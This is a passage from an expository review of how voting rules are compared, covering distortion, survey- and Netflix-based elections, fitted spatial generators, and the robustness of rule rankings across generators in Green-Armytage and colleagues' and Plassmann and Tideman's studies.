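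Some researchers avoid choosing a distribution by asking how badly a rule could do under any utilities that fit the rankings. They measure a rule's distortion, the largest possible ratio of the best candidate's total utility to the winner's. By this standard, plurality does better than Borda, the reverse of Weber's result. Plurality's distortion grows with the square of the number of candidates, the slowest growth any deterministic rule can achieve, while Borda and Copeland have unbounded distortion (Alipour and Goyal, 2026, *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*).

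Suppose half the voters rank the candidates ABDC and the other half CBDA. Borda elects B, with an average of 2 points compared with 1.5 each for A and C. If each voter values only their first choice, B has a total utility of zero. A plurality winner can't have zero total utility if each voter's utilities add up to 1, the usual assumption in this literature. With m candidates, at least 1/m of the voters rank the plurality winner first, and each of them values the winner at 1/m or more.

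The worst case is unlikely because it requires voters to consistently rank B second even though B is worth nothing to them. Alipour and Goyal argue that the conflict disappears if rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, in which rankings are random but candidates with higher utility are more likely to be placed near the top.

### Range voting's perfect score

If every voter's ratings are exactly their utilities, as in the German data, range voting is 100 per cent efficient by construction. For their spatial, IC and IAC elections, Green-Armytage and colleagues converted utilities into ratings with a linear scale. The highest utility of any voter for any candidate became the top rating, and the lowest became the bottom rating. Because all voters share this scale, the conversion doesn't change which candidate has the highest total.

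Real voters may instead give their favourite the top rating and their least-liked candidate the bottom one, however strongly they feel. Green-Armytage and colleagues call this version normalised range voting. A voter with utilities of 5, 3 and 2 would submit ratings of 1, 1/3 and 0.

Rescaling each voter's utilities to run from 0 to 1 can change which candidate has the highest total. Suppose one voter values A at 10, B at 2 and C at 0, and two others each value A at 4, B at 6 and C at 3. A has the highest total utility, with 18 compared with 14 for B and 6 for C. After rescaling, the first voter gives A 1 and B 0.2, while the other two each give A 1/3 and B 1. B now wins by 2.2 to 1.67, because each of these two voters' mild preference for B counts almost as much as the first voter's strong preference for A.

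In the German data, normalisation lowered range voting's utilitarian efficiency from 100 to 95.50 per cent, only slightly above Borda's 95.42. Nearly all of range voting's advantage over Borda therefore came from assuming that voters would report their utilities on a common scale. Normalisation also raised range voting's resistance to strategy from 18.1 to 70.3 per cent, probably because voters who already use the full scale have less to gain by exaggerating.

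Under Weber's assumptions, with three candidates and a large electorate, normalised range voting would have an effectiveness of 91.3 per cent. Stretching the ratings therefore lowers effectiveness by 8.7 points, and replacing them with Borda points lowers it by another 4.7. Most of the loss comes from discarding how strongly each voter feels overall, and the rest from discarding where the middle candidate falls between the other two.

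It is not obvious which version of range voting a comparison should use. If the two mild voters in the example gave moderate ratings only out of caution, the stretched ratings may be closer to their real utilities. A researcher who therefore measured utility by the stretched ratings would find that normalised range voting scored 100 per cent and ordinary range voting did not.

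## Elections built from surveys and real ballots

Surveys that ask people to rate politicians provide both rankings and utilities, so researchers can build elections from them without assuming a distribution for either. Merrill and Tideman built 96 elections this way in 1991 from ratings of American presidential candidates. Green-Armytage and colleagues used the method on a much larger scale.

### From ratings to elections

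The procedure has five steps:

1. Take one survey and list the politicians whom respondents could rate.
2. Form every possible group of three. Eleven politicians give 165 groups.
3. For each group, keep only the respondents who rated all three.
4. Treat each respondent's ratings as utilities, and order the politicians by rating to get a ranking.
5. If a respondent gave two politicians the same rating, count half a vote for each of the two possible rankings.

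Suppose three respondents rate four politicians from 0 to 100, and the first has never heard of D.

| Respondent | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 60 | 20 | – |
| 2 | 30 | 70 | 70 | 50 |
| 3 | 90 | 40 | 10 | 85 |

The group of candidates A, B and C forms an election with three voters. Respondents 1 and 3 rank them ABC, and respondent 2 counts as half a vote for BCA and half for CBA. A beats both rivals by 2 to 1 and has the highest total utility, with 200 against 170 for B and 100 for C.

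Respondent 1 drops out of the other three elections because they all include D. So when A, B and D compete, A and B tie at one vote each, although A beat B in the first election and nobody changed their opinion. Elections from the same survey can have different electorates, and elections that include a little-known politician leave out the people who pay least attention to politics.

Green-Armytage and colleagues used data from the Politbarometer and the American National Election Studies (ANES). The Politbarometer is a roughly monthly survey of German voters, with separate samples for East and West Germany since 1991. The ANES questions are mainly about presidential contenders. In both surveys, respondents can skip politicians they do not know.

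| | Politbarometer | ANES |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1977–2008 | 1972–2008 |
| Surveys | 610 | 10 |
| Median number of respondents | 1,012 | 2,017 |
| Median number of politicians | 11 | 8 |
| Three-candidate elections | 126,637 | 847 |

### Fewer independent elections than it seems

The 126,637 German elections are not independent. In a survey with 11 politicians, each pair appears in nine elections, with mostly the same respondents each time. If the contest between one pair is unusually close, it affects all nine.

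The usual formula for the standard error therefore makes the results look too precise. Plurality's resistance to strategy was 77.5 per cent in the German data, with a standard error of 0.12 percentage points if all 126,637 elections are treated as independent and 1.7 points if only the 610 surveys are. The real figure probably lies between the two, although it could be higher than 1.7 points because the same politicians appear in survey after survey. Small gaps, such as Borda's lead of less than a quarter of a point over minimax on utilitarian efficiency, are less certain than they would be if the elections were independent.

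Surveys with many politicians also dominate the average. A survey with 21 politicians, the most in the German data, produces 1,330 elections, while a survey with four politicians produces four elections. The results therefore mostly reflect the periods when pollsters asked about many politicians.

As a check, Green-Armytage and colleagues made all the elections the same size by drawing 99 respondents at random for each group of three. They considered the check successful because the scores were similar to the originals. It shows that the varying number of voters does not explain their results, but it does not address the overlap between elections.

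### Politicians who are not rivals

Many of the groups contain politicians who would never appear on a ballot together. The Politbarometer covers politicians both in and out of office, and a group can include two from the same party.

This probably makes plurality look worse than it would in a real contest. Suppose 60 per cent of respondents prefer both of one party's politicians to a third politician from another party, but 31 per cent rank one of the two first and 29 per cent rank the other first. The third politician wins under plurality with 40 per cent, even though a majority prefers either of the others. In a real election, the first party would usually nominate only one of its two politicians.

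Doubts about comparing ratings between people affect utilitarian efficiency but not cycles or Condorcet efficiency, because each ranking comes from a single respondent's ratings.

Green-Armytage and colleagues call the method "quasi-empirical", since the opinions are real but the elections never took place.

### Cycles and agreement in real votes

Studies of real ballots find few majority cycles. Mattei, Forshee and Goldsmith summarise the earlier work in *An Empirical Study of Voting Rules and Manipulation with Large Datasets*. Chamberlin, Cohen and Coombs examined five presidential elections of the American Psychological Association, each with 11,000 to 15,000 ballots. They found no cycles, and of the six rules they compared, only plurality regularly disagreed with the rest. Felsenthal, Maoz and Rapoport found much the same in 36 elections held by European unions and professional organisations.

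Regenwetter and co-authors analysed APA ballots from later years and again found that the rules usually agreed. Their book *Behavioral Social Choice* (2006) compares theories of voting with data on how people vote. If rankings were uniformly random, as voting theory usually assumes, cycles and disagreements between rules would be common, but these ballots contain few of either.

Five elections, or even 36, are too few to measure rare events. If cycles occurred in 1 per cent of elections, a set of 36 independent elections would contain none about 70 per cent of the time. Mattei and colleagues therefore used the Netflix Prize data, which contain about 100 million ratings of 17,770 films by 480,189 users. Users had a reason to rate honestly because accurate ratings improved their recommendations.

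They divided the films at random into ten sets and searched each set for groups of three films that at least 350 users had rated without ties. This gave 14,003,522 elections. A similar search for groups of four films gave 11,362,358 elections. The median number of voters per election ranged from about 420 to 610 across the sets.

With four candidates, at most about 0.2 per cent of the elections had a cycle at the top and thus no Condorcet winner. Under impartial culture (IC), the share would be about 17.5 per cent in a large electorate. Most of the other cycles were among losing films, as Felsenthal and co-authors also found in their 36 elections.

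The rules also tended to agree. Mattei and colleagues compared each rule's full ranking of the films with the ranking under Copeland, which orders candidates by their number of one-to-one wins. The average rank correlation was about 0.98 for Borda and for a repeated version of instant runoff. For plurality, it fell from about 0.92 with three films to 0.87 with four. For approval of each voter's top two films, it rose from 0.90 to 0.96, probably because approving two of three films only identifies each voter's least favorite.

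Plurality was better at finding the winner than at ranking the other candidates. Its Condorcet efficiency was about 95 per cent, roughly the same as for Borda and instant runoff. The Netflix elections therefore provide little evidence about which of these three rules is best at electing Condorcet winners, but they suggest that the choice among them matters less than it would under IC.

### What dropping ties does

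The strict-order requirement may explain some of this agreement. On a five-point scale, many users give two of the three films the same rating, and Mattei and colleagues leave those users out of the election. They acknowledge that this selects for elections in which many voters have clear preferences.

Leaving out ties can also change the winner. Suppose 1,000 users rate three films: 600 give A and B four stars each and C two stars, 250 rank the films CAB, and 150 rank them CBA. If each tied vote counts as half ABC and half BAC, as in the survey elections, A is the Condorcet winner, beating B by 550 to 450 and C by 600 to 400. If the 600 tied votes are left out, the other 400 are still enough to count as an election, and C wins because all 400 rank it first.

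The Netflix data also contain very few single-peaked elections, only 1,453 of the 14 million three-film elections, or about 0.01 per cent. But the test is very strict, because a three-film election is single-peaked only if there is a film that no voter ranks last. If 1 per cent of a population ranks the middle film last, a sample of 600 voters will pass the test about once in 400 tries. So although the result rules out perfectly single-peaked preferences, most people's preferences could still fit a line.

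### How closely the generators match the ratings

Mattei and colleagues also compared the share of voters with each ranking in each election to the shares that several generators predict. They measured distance as the square root of the sum of the squared differences. With three films, the average distance from IC was about 0.31. Sampling noise would produce only about 0.04 in elections of this size, so IC fits very badly.

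Two of the other models have parameters that the researchers could adjust to each election:

- The dual culture requires opposite rankings, such as ABC and CBA, to be equally common. Its average distance was 0.28.
- The uniform culture allows any division of first places but requires voters with the same favourite to split evenly over the other two candidates. Its average distance was 0.17.

With three candidates, both models have two free parameters, so the uniform culture's better fit is not simply due to greater flexibility. Mattei and colleagues suggest that the better fit reflects how they chose the films. When a widely admired film is compared with two poor ones, it gets most of the first places, and users may not care much which of the other two is worse. Still, they conclude that none of these models describes the data well.

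Impartial anonymous culture (IAC) does better on how unevenly voters divide among the rankings, and may be about right. For a large electorate, its average distance from uniform shares is about 0.33, close to the 0.31 in the Netflix elections. (Mattei and colleagues give 0.23 for their simulated IAC elections, which suggests that their program did not draw every division of the voters with equal probability.) But IAC makes all divisions equally likely, while real voters favour some patterns over others.

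### Fitting a generator to votes

Researchers can also fit a generator to real votes and then simulate as many elections as they need. In *Modeling the Outcomes of Vote-Casting in Actual Elections*, Tideman and Plassmann (2012) tested twelve models on two collections of three-candidate rankings from elections and surveys. A two-dimensional spatial model fitted far better than the other eleven, which included IC and IAC.

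The model places three candidates in a plane, with voters normally distributed around a centre. For each pair of candidates, a line halfway between them separates the voters who prefer one from those who prefer the other. The three lines meet at a single point and divide the plane into six wedges, one for each ranking. The share of voters in each wedge is the probability of its ranking.

These shares depend on only four numbers: the distance from the meeting point to the centre of the electorate and the angles of the three lines. If the lines meet at the centre, every contest is tied. If they also cross at equal angles, every ranking has probability 1/6, so IC is a special case of the model. As the meeting point moves away from the centre, at least two of the three contests become more decisive. The researchers draw the four numbers from distributions they fitted to real votes.

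*How frequently do different voting rules encounter voting paradoxes in three-candidate elections?* (Plassmann and Tideman, 2013) used the fitted model to simulate 16 million elections with 10 to 1,000,001 voters. It tested 14 rules for ties and nine paradoxes, such as failing to elect a Condorcet winner or electing a candidate who loses every head-to-head contest.

In large electorates, cycles occurred in only about 0.085 per cent of elections, compared with 8.8 per cent under IC and 6.25 per cent under IAC. Even this low rate is puzzling, because voters distributed symmetrically around a centre should not produce cycles in a very large electorate. If chance caused the cycles, they should have become rarer as the electorate grew from 10,000 to a million voters, but the rate stayed the same. Something else in the simulation, such as numerical error, must be producing them.

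The table shows how often four rules failed to elect the Condorcet winner, in per cent. Plassmann and Tideman took the IC figures from Merrill and the IAC figures from Gehrlein and Lepelley.

| Rule | IC, 25 voters | Fitted model, 21 voters | IAC, many voters | Fitted model, 1,000,000 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coombs | 3.7 | 0.8 | – | 0.3 |
| Borda | 9.2 | 5.6 | 8.9 | 2.6 |
| Plurality | 20.9 | 9.2 | 11.9 | 4.5 |
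| Anti-plurality | – | 20.9 | 37.0 | 13.7 |

The failure rates fall by about two fifths to four fifths, but the order of the rules stays the same wherever the table allows a comparison. Borda's lead over plurality shrinks from 11.7 percentage points under IC with 25 voters to 1.9 in the fitted model with a million voters, which matters to anyone deciding whether changing the electoral system is worthwhile.

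Realistic rates also help in judging how serious a rule's theoretical flaws are. Borda can reject a candidate whom a majority ranks first, which many people would consider disqualifying. In the fitted model, this happened in about one in 2,500 elections with 1,000 or more voters, compared with about one in 34 under anti-plurality.

### How much the fit settles

Plassmann and Tideman recommend two Condorcet rules, Black's and Nanson's (which repeatedly removes every candidate with an average or below-average Borda score). They base this partly on how often each rule suffers at least one anomaly. That measure favours Condorcet rules whatever the generator, because it counts failing to elect the Condorcet winner as an anomaly, and Condorcet rules by definition can't fail this way. In elections with 1,000,001 voters, plurality had at least one anomaly 4.56 per cent of the time and failed to elect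 the Condorcet winner 4.48 per cent of the time, so nearly all its anomalous elections included this failure.

The generator matters more for the choice among Condorcet rules, where differences appear mainly in small elections. With 10 voters, Black's rule produced a tie in 6.48 per cent of elections and Nanson's in 14.88 per cent. With 1,000 voters, the figures were close to zero for Black's rule and 0.25 per cent for Nanson's.

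The number of voters can also change the ranking of other rules under the same fitted model. With 11 voters, plurality had a higher rate of failing to elect the Condorcet winner than Bucklin did (9.87 against 7.85 per cent). With 21 voters, plurality's failure rate was lower (9.17 against 10.21 per cent), and with a million voters, Bucklin's was more than twice plurality's.

Two generators fitted to real votes can also produce very different failure rates. Plassmann and Tideman cite a model that Hal Stern fitted to ballots from the APA's 1980 presidential election. With 201 voters, plurality failed to elect the Condorcet winner in 13.4 per cent of elections in Stern's model, compared with 6.4 per cent in the spatial model with 101 voters. Coombs failed in 0.006 per cent, compared with about 0.5 per cent. The order of Coombs, Borda and plurality was again the same in both models.

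A good fit to rankings also doesn't show that a model's utilities are correct. *Which voting rule is most likely to choose the “best” candidate?* (Tideman and Plassmann, 2014) used a spatial model of this kind to test how often 14 rules elect the best candidate. Black's rule tended to do best, while plurality, anti-plurality and Bucklin tended to do worst. But the spatial model defines which candidate is best, and ballots that contain only rankings can't show whether that definition is correct.

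So far the method works only for three candidates. Simulating larger elections is easy, but Plassmann and Tideman had not found parameters that reproduce real votes with four or more candidates. The fitted model therefore can't be used to check the results of Chamberlin and Cohen or Merrill for four and five candidates, where the spread of the candidates made a large difference.

### Incomplete ballots

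Real ballots are often incomplete, and researchers have to decide how to count them. Plassmann and Tideman treat a ballot that lists only A as half a vote for ABC and half for ACB. This lets them apply every rule, including those that need complete rankings, though they accept that the approach may be too demanding when there are many candidates.

The choice can decide the winner. Suppose 48 voters list only A, 40 rank the candidates BCA and 12 rank them CBA.

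- If the 48 incomplete ballots count as half ABC and half ACB, Borda elects B, with 116 points against 96 for A and 88 for C.
- If unlisted candidates get no points, Borda elects A, with 96 points against 92 for B and 64 for C.
- If the researcher discards incomplete ballots, A has no first places left, and plurality elects B instead of A.

B is the Condorcet winner on the original ballots, since 52 of the 100 voters prefer B to A. A study could therefore find that Borda succeeds or fails depending on how the study fills in the missing places.

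None of these treatments is right for every voter. Someone who lists only A might be indifferent between B and C, know too little about them, or dislike both. Splitting the vote suits the indifferent voter, but the uninformed one might have a clear preference after learning more.

### Ballots depend on the rule

Plassmann and Tideman argue that estimating how often paradoxes occur requires knowing only how likely each combination of ballots is, not a theory of why people vote as they do. This works for the rule under which people voted, but comparing rules means applying other rules to the same ballots, and people might have voted differently under those rules.

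Using ballots cast under one voting rule to evaluate another could bias the comparison. Under Borda, voters can benefit from burying a rival low on the ballot, but Green-Armytage and colleagues note that they cannot under plurality, runoffs or instant runoff. Ballots from instant-runoff elections should therefore contain little burying, so a researcher who applies Borda to them might be using more honest ballots than voters would cast under that rule.

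Survey answers and film ratings avoid this problem because no election depends on them. They are therefore better evidence of sincere preferences than ballots are, but they don't show how people vote when something is at stake. A comparison of how often each rule gives voters an opportunity to vote strategically should start from sincere preferences. Predicting who would win under a new rule also requires a model of how voters would adapt to it.

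The voting rule can also affect who runs. Green-Armytage and colleagues cite earlier work showing that instant runoff gives candidates a reason to withdraw more often than a variant that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. Ballots from an instant-runoff election may therefore omit candidates who would have run under the variant, and recounting those ballots under the variant cannot correct for the omission.

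### Which elections get studied

Complete rankings exist only for elections in which someone asked for them, and these elections are few and unusual. In *Analyzing the Practical Relevance of Voting Paradoxes via Ehrhart Theory, Computer Simulations*, Brandt, Geist and Strobel found only 314 elections in PrefLib that suited their purposes. They added 11 million elections from the Netflix data, about 35,000 for each one from PrefLib.

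The type of electorate can affect the results. Richard Niemi found single-peaked preferences in university elections, but nearly all the other studies that Mattei and colleagues review did not. He noted that the university voters were unusually alike. Psychologists choosing a president of their association may also differ from a national electorate.

Green-Armytage and colleagues doubt that elections have one true distribution, since preferences vary with the time, place and purpose of the vote. On that view, real data can show that a generator is badly wrong about a particular kind of election, as the Netflix ratings do for IC, but a generator that fits one kind may not fit another. For example, a close fit to three-candidate votes or film ratings is not enough to justify a simulation of city elections with six candidates, which needs evidence from similar elections.

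## The same rules scored under several generators

Studies that use different generators often also differ in their rules, criteria and numbers of voters, which makes it hard to isolate the generator's effect. Green-Armytage and colleagues scored the same 54 rules on the same two criteria under six generators. Two are the German and American survey elections from the previous section. The other four are IC, IAC, and spatial models with one and eight dimensions, each with 99 voters and 30,000 elections. Every election has three candidates.

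The abstract calls the results "highly robust across data-generating processes". This claim is true of only some of the results, and the correlations it is based on cannot show which ones.

None of the six generators varies how widely the candidates are spread relative to the voters, which Merrill's simulations showed can matter a lot. Both spatial models draw voters and candidates from the same normal distribution, so the two groups always have the same spread.

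### The 54 rules

With first place worth 1 point and last place 0, Green-Armytage and colleagues give second place eleven values, s, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, to form four families:

- Positional rules run from plurality (s = 0) through Borda (s = 0.5) to anti-plurality (s = 1).
- Elimination rules remove the candidate with the fewest points, then hold a majority vote between the other two. They run from instant runoff through Baldwin to Coombs.
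- Condorcet-positional rules elect the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise the positional winner.
- Condorcet-elimination rules do the same with the elimination winner. The first of them is Condorcet-Hare, which uses instant runoff when there is no Condorcet winner.

The other ten rules include range voting, approval, minimax and random dictator, which elects the first choice on one ballot drawn at random. The total of 54 counts Baldwin twice, because it always elects a Condorcet winner anyway when one exists.

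The table gives percentage scores from the German survey. The last two columns show the scores when the rule first elects any Condorcet winner.

| Rule | Resistance | Efficiency | Resistance, Condorcet version | Efficiency, Condorcet version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 98.04 | 94.45 | 98.04 | 95.16 |
| Baldwin | 84.41 | 95.17 | 84.41 | 95.17 |
| Plurality | 77.49 | 90.27 | 80.03 | 95.15 |
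| Coombs | 65.72 | 94.85 | 76.27 | 95.20 |
| Borda | 62.26 | 95.42 | 76.92 | 95.24 |
| Anti-plurality | 55.13 | 87.66 | 86.06 | 95.24 |
| Range voting | 18.14 | 100.00 | 70.84 | 95.35 |
| Random dictator | 100.00 | 51.81 | – | – |

Resistance varies much more than efficiency. Moving from Condorcet-Hare to Borda gains 0.26 percentage points of efficiency and loses 35.78 points of resistance. Green-Armytage and colleagues therefore favour Condorcet-Hare unless voters are sure to be honest, as friends choosing a restaurant might be.

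The Condorcet rules have nearly the same efficiency because most of these elections have a Condorcet winner. Their shared score is roughly the probability that the Condorcet winner also has the highest total utility. *Condorcet Meets Bentham* (Pivato, 2014) gives a condition on voters' utilities under which a Condorcet winner exists and has the highest total utility. In a large population, some plausible random processes almost certainly produce utilities that meet this condition. A generator of that kind would give every Condorcet rule an efficiency near 100 per cent, so it could not distinguish between them.

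### Correlations between generators

Each correlation below compares the scores of all 54 rules under two generators.

| Generators | Resistance | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| German and American surveys | 0.990 | 0.946 |
| German survey and eight-dimensional model | 0.810 (misprint) | 0.987 |
| German survey and IAC | 0.979 | 0.862 |
| German survey and one-dimensional model | 0.810 | 0.589 |
| German survey and IC | 0.566 | 0.841 |
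| One-dimensional model and IC | 0.331 | 0.471 |

The accepted manuscript prints 0.810 for resistance in both the second row and the fourth. The first of these cannot be right if the neighbouring entries are. When one set of scores has correlations r₁ and r₂ with two others, the correlation between those two must lie within

r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

The American survey has a correlation of 0.990 with the German survey and 0.977 with the eight-dimensional model, so the missing figure must lie between about 0.937 and 0.997. The correlations with IAC imply almost the same range. The paper's text also describes the resistance scores from these generators as remarkably similar, so the 0.810 is probably a copy of the one-dimensional figure.

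With that entry corrected, IAC, the eight-dimensional model and the two surveys agree closely on resistance. Green-Armytage and colleagues take this as a sign that these four resemble real elections more than IC and the one-dimensional model do. But models can agree with each other and still be unrealistic, so the useful evidence is how closely each one matches the surveys, which depends on the criterion. IC is furthest from the German survey on resistance. On efficiency, the one-dimensional model is furthest, and IC is almost as close as IAC.

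### What a high correlation can hide

Suppose four rules have the following scores under two generators.

| Rule | First generator | Second generator |
|---|---|---|
| W | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| X | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Y | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Z | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The correlation is about 0.98, although the first three rules finish in opposite orders. Z is so far below the others that it almost entirely determines the correlation. Without Z, the correlation is −0.94.

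Kendall's tau compares the order directly. It takes every pair of rules and checks whether the two generators put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs.

Tau is 1 when two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Here the three pairs that include Z keep their order and the other three reverse, so tau is 0.

The same problem could affect the German efficiency scores. Random dictator scores 51.81 per cent and no other rule scores below 87, so removing it cuts the variance of the scores by 92 per cent. Of the 54 rules, 39 score between 95.03 and 95.50. If a second generator reversed the order of these 39 rules within that range and left the other 15 scores unchanged, the correlation between the two sets of scores would still be above 0.999, but tau would be about 0.

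An efficiency correlation of 0.987 between two generators therefore shows that the same rules do very badly under both, but it gives almost no information about the order of the good rules.

The resistance correlations are more informative, because those scores are spread widely and no single rule dominates. Removing range voting, the most extreme rule, would cut the variance by only about a third. But the correlations still depend on which rules the researchers chose. Forty-four of the 54 rules belong to the four families, where neighbouring rules have similar scores, so the correlations partly measure whether each family's curve of scores keeps its shape across generators. A shorter list of well-known rules could give different correlations.

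Tau has weaknesses too. It counts a reversal between rules 0.01 points apart as heavily as one between rules 20 points apart, and it gives no extra weight to first place. If the top two of 54 rules swapped places and nothing else changed, tau would fall only from 1 to 0.999. Someone choosing a rule needs to see which rules lead under each generator and by how much.

### Where the order changes

Instant runoff and Condorcet-Hare lose their usual lead on resistance in the one-dimensional model, where Condorcet-anti-plurality overtakes them. An election with 100 voters on a line shows how this can happen:

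- 40 voters rank the candidates ABC.
- 11 rank them BAC.
- 9 rank them BCA.
- 40 rank them CBA.

B is the Condorcet winner, beating each rival 60 to 40, but only 20 voters rank B first. Instant runoff eliminates B and elects A by 51 to 49. The 60 voters who prefer B to A could elect B by all ranking B first, so the election is open to strategic voting.

Condorcet-Hare elects B, but A's 40 supporters can respond by ranking B below C. C then beats B by 80 to 20, which creates a cycle. Instant runoff breaks the cycle by removing B, and A wins.

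The same strategy fails under Condorcet-anti-plurality. After A's supporters create the cycle, the candidate with the fewest last places wins. A has 49 last places, all from voters who prefer B to A and have no reason to help A. The other 51 last places are split between B and C, so one of them has at most 25 and beats A. C's supporters cannot succeed either, because 51 voters rank C last.

In general, a challenger can win such a cycle only if at most a third of voters rank that challenger last. A candidate at one end of a line is the last choice of everyone nearer the other end, so this condition often fails. With more dimensions, last-place rankings are less concentrated on two candidates.

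This also helps to explain the choice of eight dimensions. Two would be too few, even though any three candidates lie in a plane, because three random points in two dimensions often fall nearly in a line. This rarely happens in a high-dimensional space. Adding dimensions beyond eight still changes the resistance scores, but by less each time.

IC produces a different reversal. Because the candidates are nearly tied, most rules have resistance scores close to zero, but rules near instant runoff and rules near anti-plurality do better. Anti-plurality should score about one half in a large IC electorate. Suppose A wins with the fewest last places. Voters who prefer B to A cannot remove any of B's last places, but some of them can move their own last places between A and C. They can therefore elect B only if fewer than a third of voters rank B last. One candidate or two may fall below a third,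 with equal probability, and the election is safe when only A does, so about half the elections are safe. Under plurality, almost no election is safe, because the winner has about a third of first places and about half the voters prefer each rival to the winner.

Anti-plurality is far more resistant than plurality under IC, but 22 percentage points less resistant in the German survey. The size of the electorate contributes to this difference, as the resistance scores under IC moved closer to those from the surveys with nine voters instead of 99.

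Among the rules that use rankings, a positional rule has the highest efficiency, or ties for it, under every generator except the one-dimensional model, where all the Condorcet rules do better.

The bottom of the efficiency ranking is steadier, and plurality and anti-plurality were near it in Tideman and Plassmann's spatial model too.

### Gaps and sampling error

The 95 per cent margin of error for a single score is at most about 0.3 percentage points for the German survey, 0.6 for each of the four models and 3.4 for the American survey, which supplies only 847 elections.

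These margins exaggerate the uncertainty about the difference between two rules, because both rules face the same elections and often succeed or fail together. If only the first rule succeeds in a share x of elections and only the second in a share y, the gap is x − y and its standard error is

√((x + y − (x − y)²)/T),

where T is the number of independent elections. Suppose the first rule alone succeeds in 1.5 per cent of 847 elections and the second alone in 0.5 per cent, with both rules scoring about 95 per cent. The gap is 1 percentage point and its standard error is 0.48 points. If each rule had faced its own 847 elections, the standard error would be 1.06 points, and the same gap could easily be chance.

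By either calculation, instant runoff's 20.6-point lead over plurality on resistance in the German survey is beyond doubt. The order of the most efficient rules is less certain. Borda leads Black's rule by 0.18 points in the German survey, equivalent to about one and a half elections in the American survey. It is not surprising that a positional rule, an elimination rule and a Condorcet-positional rule tie for first place in the American survey. Neither calculation allows for the overlap between survey elections.

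### What holds under every generator

Some comparisons hold on every profile, so changing the generator cannot reverse them. Green-Armytage and colleagues prove that, for most rules, modifying the rule to elect the Condorcet winner whenever one exists never creates an opportunity for strategic voting on a profile that had none.

The proof requires a property called conditional majority determination, which a rule has if any majority that knows how everyone else will vote can elect whomever it wants. Plurality has it because the majority can all put the same candidate first. Borda has it too. Some members of the majority can cancel the minority's ballots by putting their own candidate first and ranking the other two in the opposite order from the minority, while the rest add to their candidate's lead.

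Suppose rule X has the property, A wins under X, and no group can gain by voting insincerely. The argument then has four steps:

1. No majority prefers another candidate, B, to A, because that majority could have elected B.
2. No candidate except A can therefore be the Condorcet winner. If A is the Condorcet winner, the new version of X elects A for that reason, and if nobody is, it falls back on X and elects A anyway.
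3. Voters who prefer B to A cannot make B the Condorcet winner. They are not a majority, and they already rank B above A.
4. They could still prevent A from being the Condorcet winner, but the rule would then fall back on X, under which they cannot elect B.

The new version of X is therefore also safe on that profile. This holds for every profile on which X is safe, so the new version's resistance score is at least as high as X's under any generator.

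Only random dictator and the positional rules with s above 0.5 lack the property. Suppose 40 voters rank A last under anti-plurality and the other 60 want to elect A. Those 60 can only divide their last places between B and C, so one of the two gets 30 or fewer and beats A.

For such rules, the Condorcet version can be easier to manipulate than the original. Suppose 48 voters rank the candidates ABC, 49 rank them BCA and 3 rank them CAB. B has only three last places and wins under anti-plurality, and no group can get a result it prefers by voting insincerely. The majorities form a cycle, so Condorcet-anti-plurality also elects B. But 51 voters prefer A to B, and if they all rank A first, A becomes the Condorcet winner. These cases seem to be rare, since the Condorcet version never had a lower resistance score than the original under any of the six generators.

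A further proposition is that, with three candidates, each elimination rule from instant runoff to Baldwin has exactly the same resistance as its Condorcet version. The case for Condorcet-Hare over instant runoff therefore depends on its efficiency, which is 0.71 percentage points higher in the German survey.

Instant runoff must also have at least as high a resistance score as plurality in all six columns of results, and in any column added later, because with three candidates and no ties it is safe whenever plurality is. If plurality elects A and is safe, more voters must rank A first than prefer B to A, and likewise for C. Under instant runoff, B can receive first places only from voters who prefer B to A, even if they vote strategically. A is therefore always ahead of B in the first round and cannot be eliminated. If B reaches the final round, A wins it, because more voters prefer A to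 B than B to A.

These guarantees cover only particular pairs of rules, so they leave most of the ranking undetermined. For example, Black's rule is at least as resistant as Borda under any generator, but no such guarantee compares it with plurality, which scores half a point higher than Black's rule in the German survey.

### Different measures for different electorates

Laslier changes the measure of success along with the generator because, in his view, the right measure depends on what a group is trying to do.

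In the first of his four types of electorate, voters share a goal but make mistakes about which candidate is best. They compare candidates two at a time, and are more likely to be right the further apart the two are in the true ranking. In the setting he uses most, voters are right about 60 per cent of the time for neighbouring candidates and 87 per cent for candidates four places apart. A voter's answers can form a cycle, so the voter may have no clear favourite and plurality is undefined.

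The second type is IC. In the third, which represents pure conflict, each candidate proposes a division of a fixed sum, and voters care only about their own shares. Laslier scores the winner by the Gini index, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same share and approaches 1 when one person has everything. The fourth type is a spatial model.

The table gives results for sincere voting with 11 voters and five candidates.

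| Electorate | Measure | Plurality | Borda | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared goal | Winner's average place in the true ranking | – | 1.12 | 1.73 |
| IC | Elects the Borda winner | 58.6% | 100% | 78.0% |
| Division of a fixed sum | Average Gini index | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| One-dimensional model | Elects the Condorcet winner | 52.8% | 77.7% | 100% |

Borda does better than plurality in all three rows that include both. Its comparison with Copeland is less informative, because Borda cannot lose in the second row and Copeland cannot lose in the fourth. Each is scored there against a winner it always elects. The generator and the measure change together, so the table cannot show how much of the difference comes from either.

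The first row is a fairer test. The best candidate is hardest to distinguish from the second best, so the majority between them can easily be wrong, and that one loss prevents the best candidate from being the Condorcet winner. Borda also uses the easier comparisons with weaker candidates. This advantage comes from assuming that voters make fewer mistakes in those comparisons, and it would disappear if all comparisons were equally hard.

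Another argument against plurality, which can't be seen from rankings alone, is that under the division model it produces more inequality than choosing a proposal at random. The plurality winner's average Gini index is 0.57 with 99 voters and 15 candidates, while a random choice averages 0.42. To be the favourite of several voters, a proposal must give them large shares, which leaves little for everyone else.

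This generator also produces many more cycles than IC. With 11 voters and 15 candidates, 2.9 per cent of its elections have a Condorcet winner, compared with 44.5 per cent under IC. Real disputes over money may therefore be worse for Condorcet rules than IC, the supposed worst case.

### When voters respond to polls

Laslier also lets all voters respond strategically to the same poll. Under Borda, voters who prefer the leader to the main challenger put the leader first and the challenger last, and the others do the opposite. Both groups fill the remaining high places with candidates who seem to pose no threat.

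When 11 voters from the shared-goal electorate choose among 15 candidates, the winner under sincere Borda voting has an average true place of 1.10. After one round of responses, the average is 14.41, nearly the worst possible.

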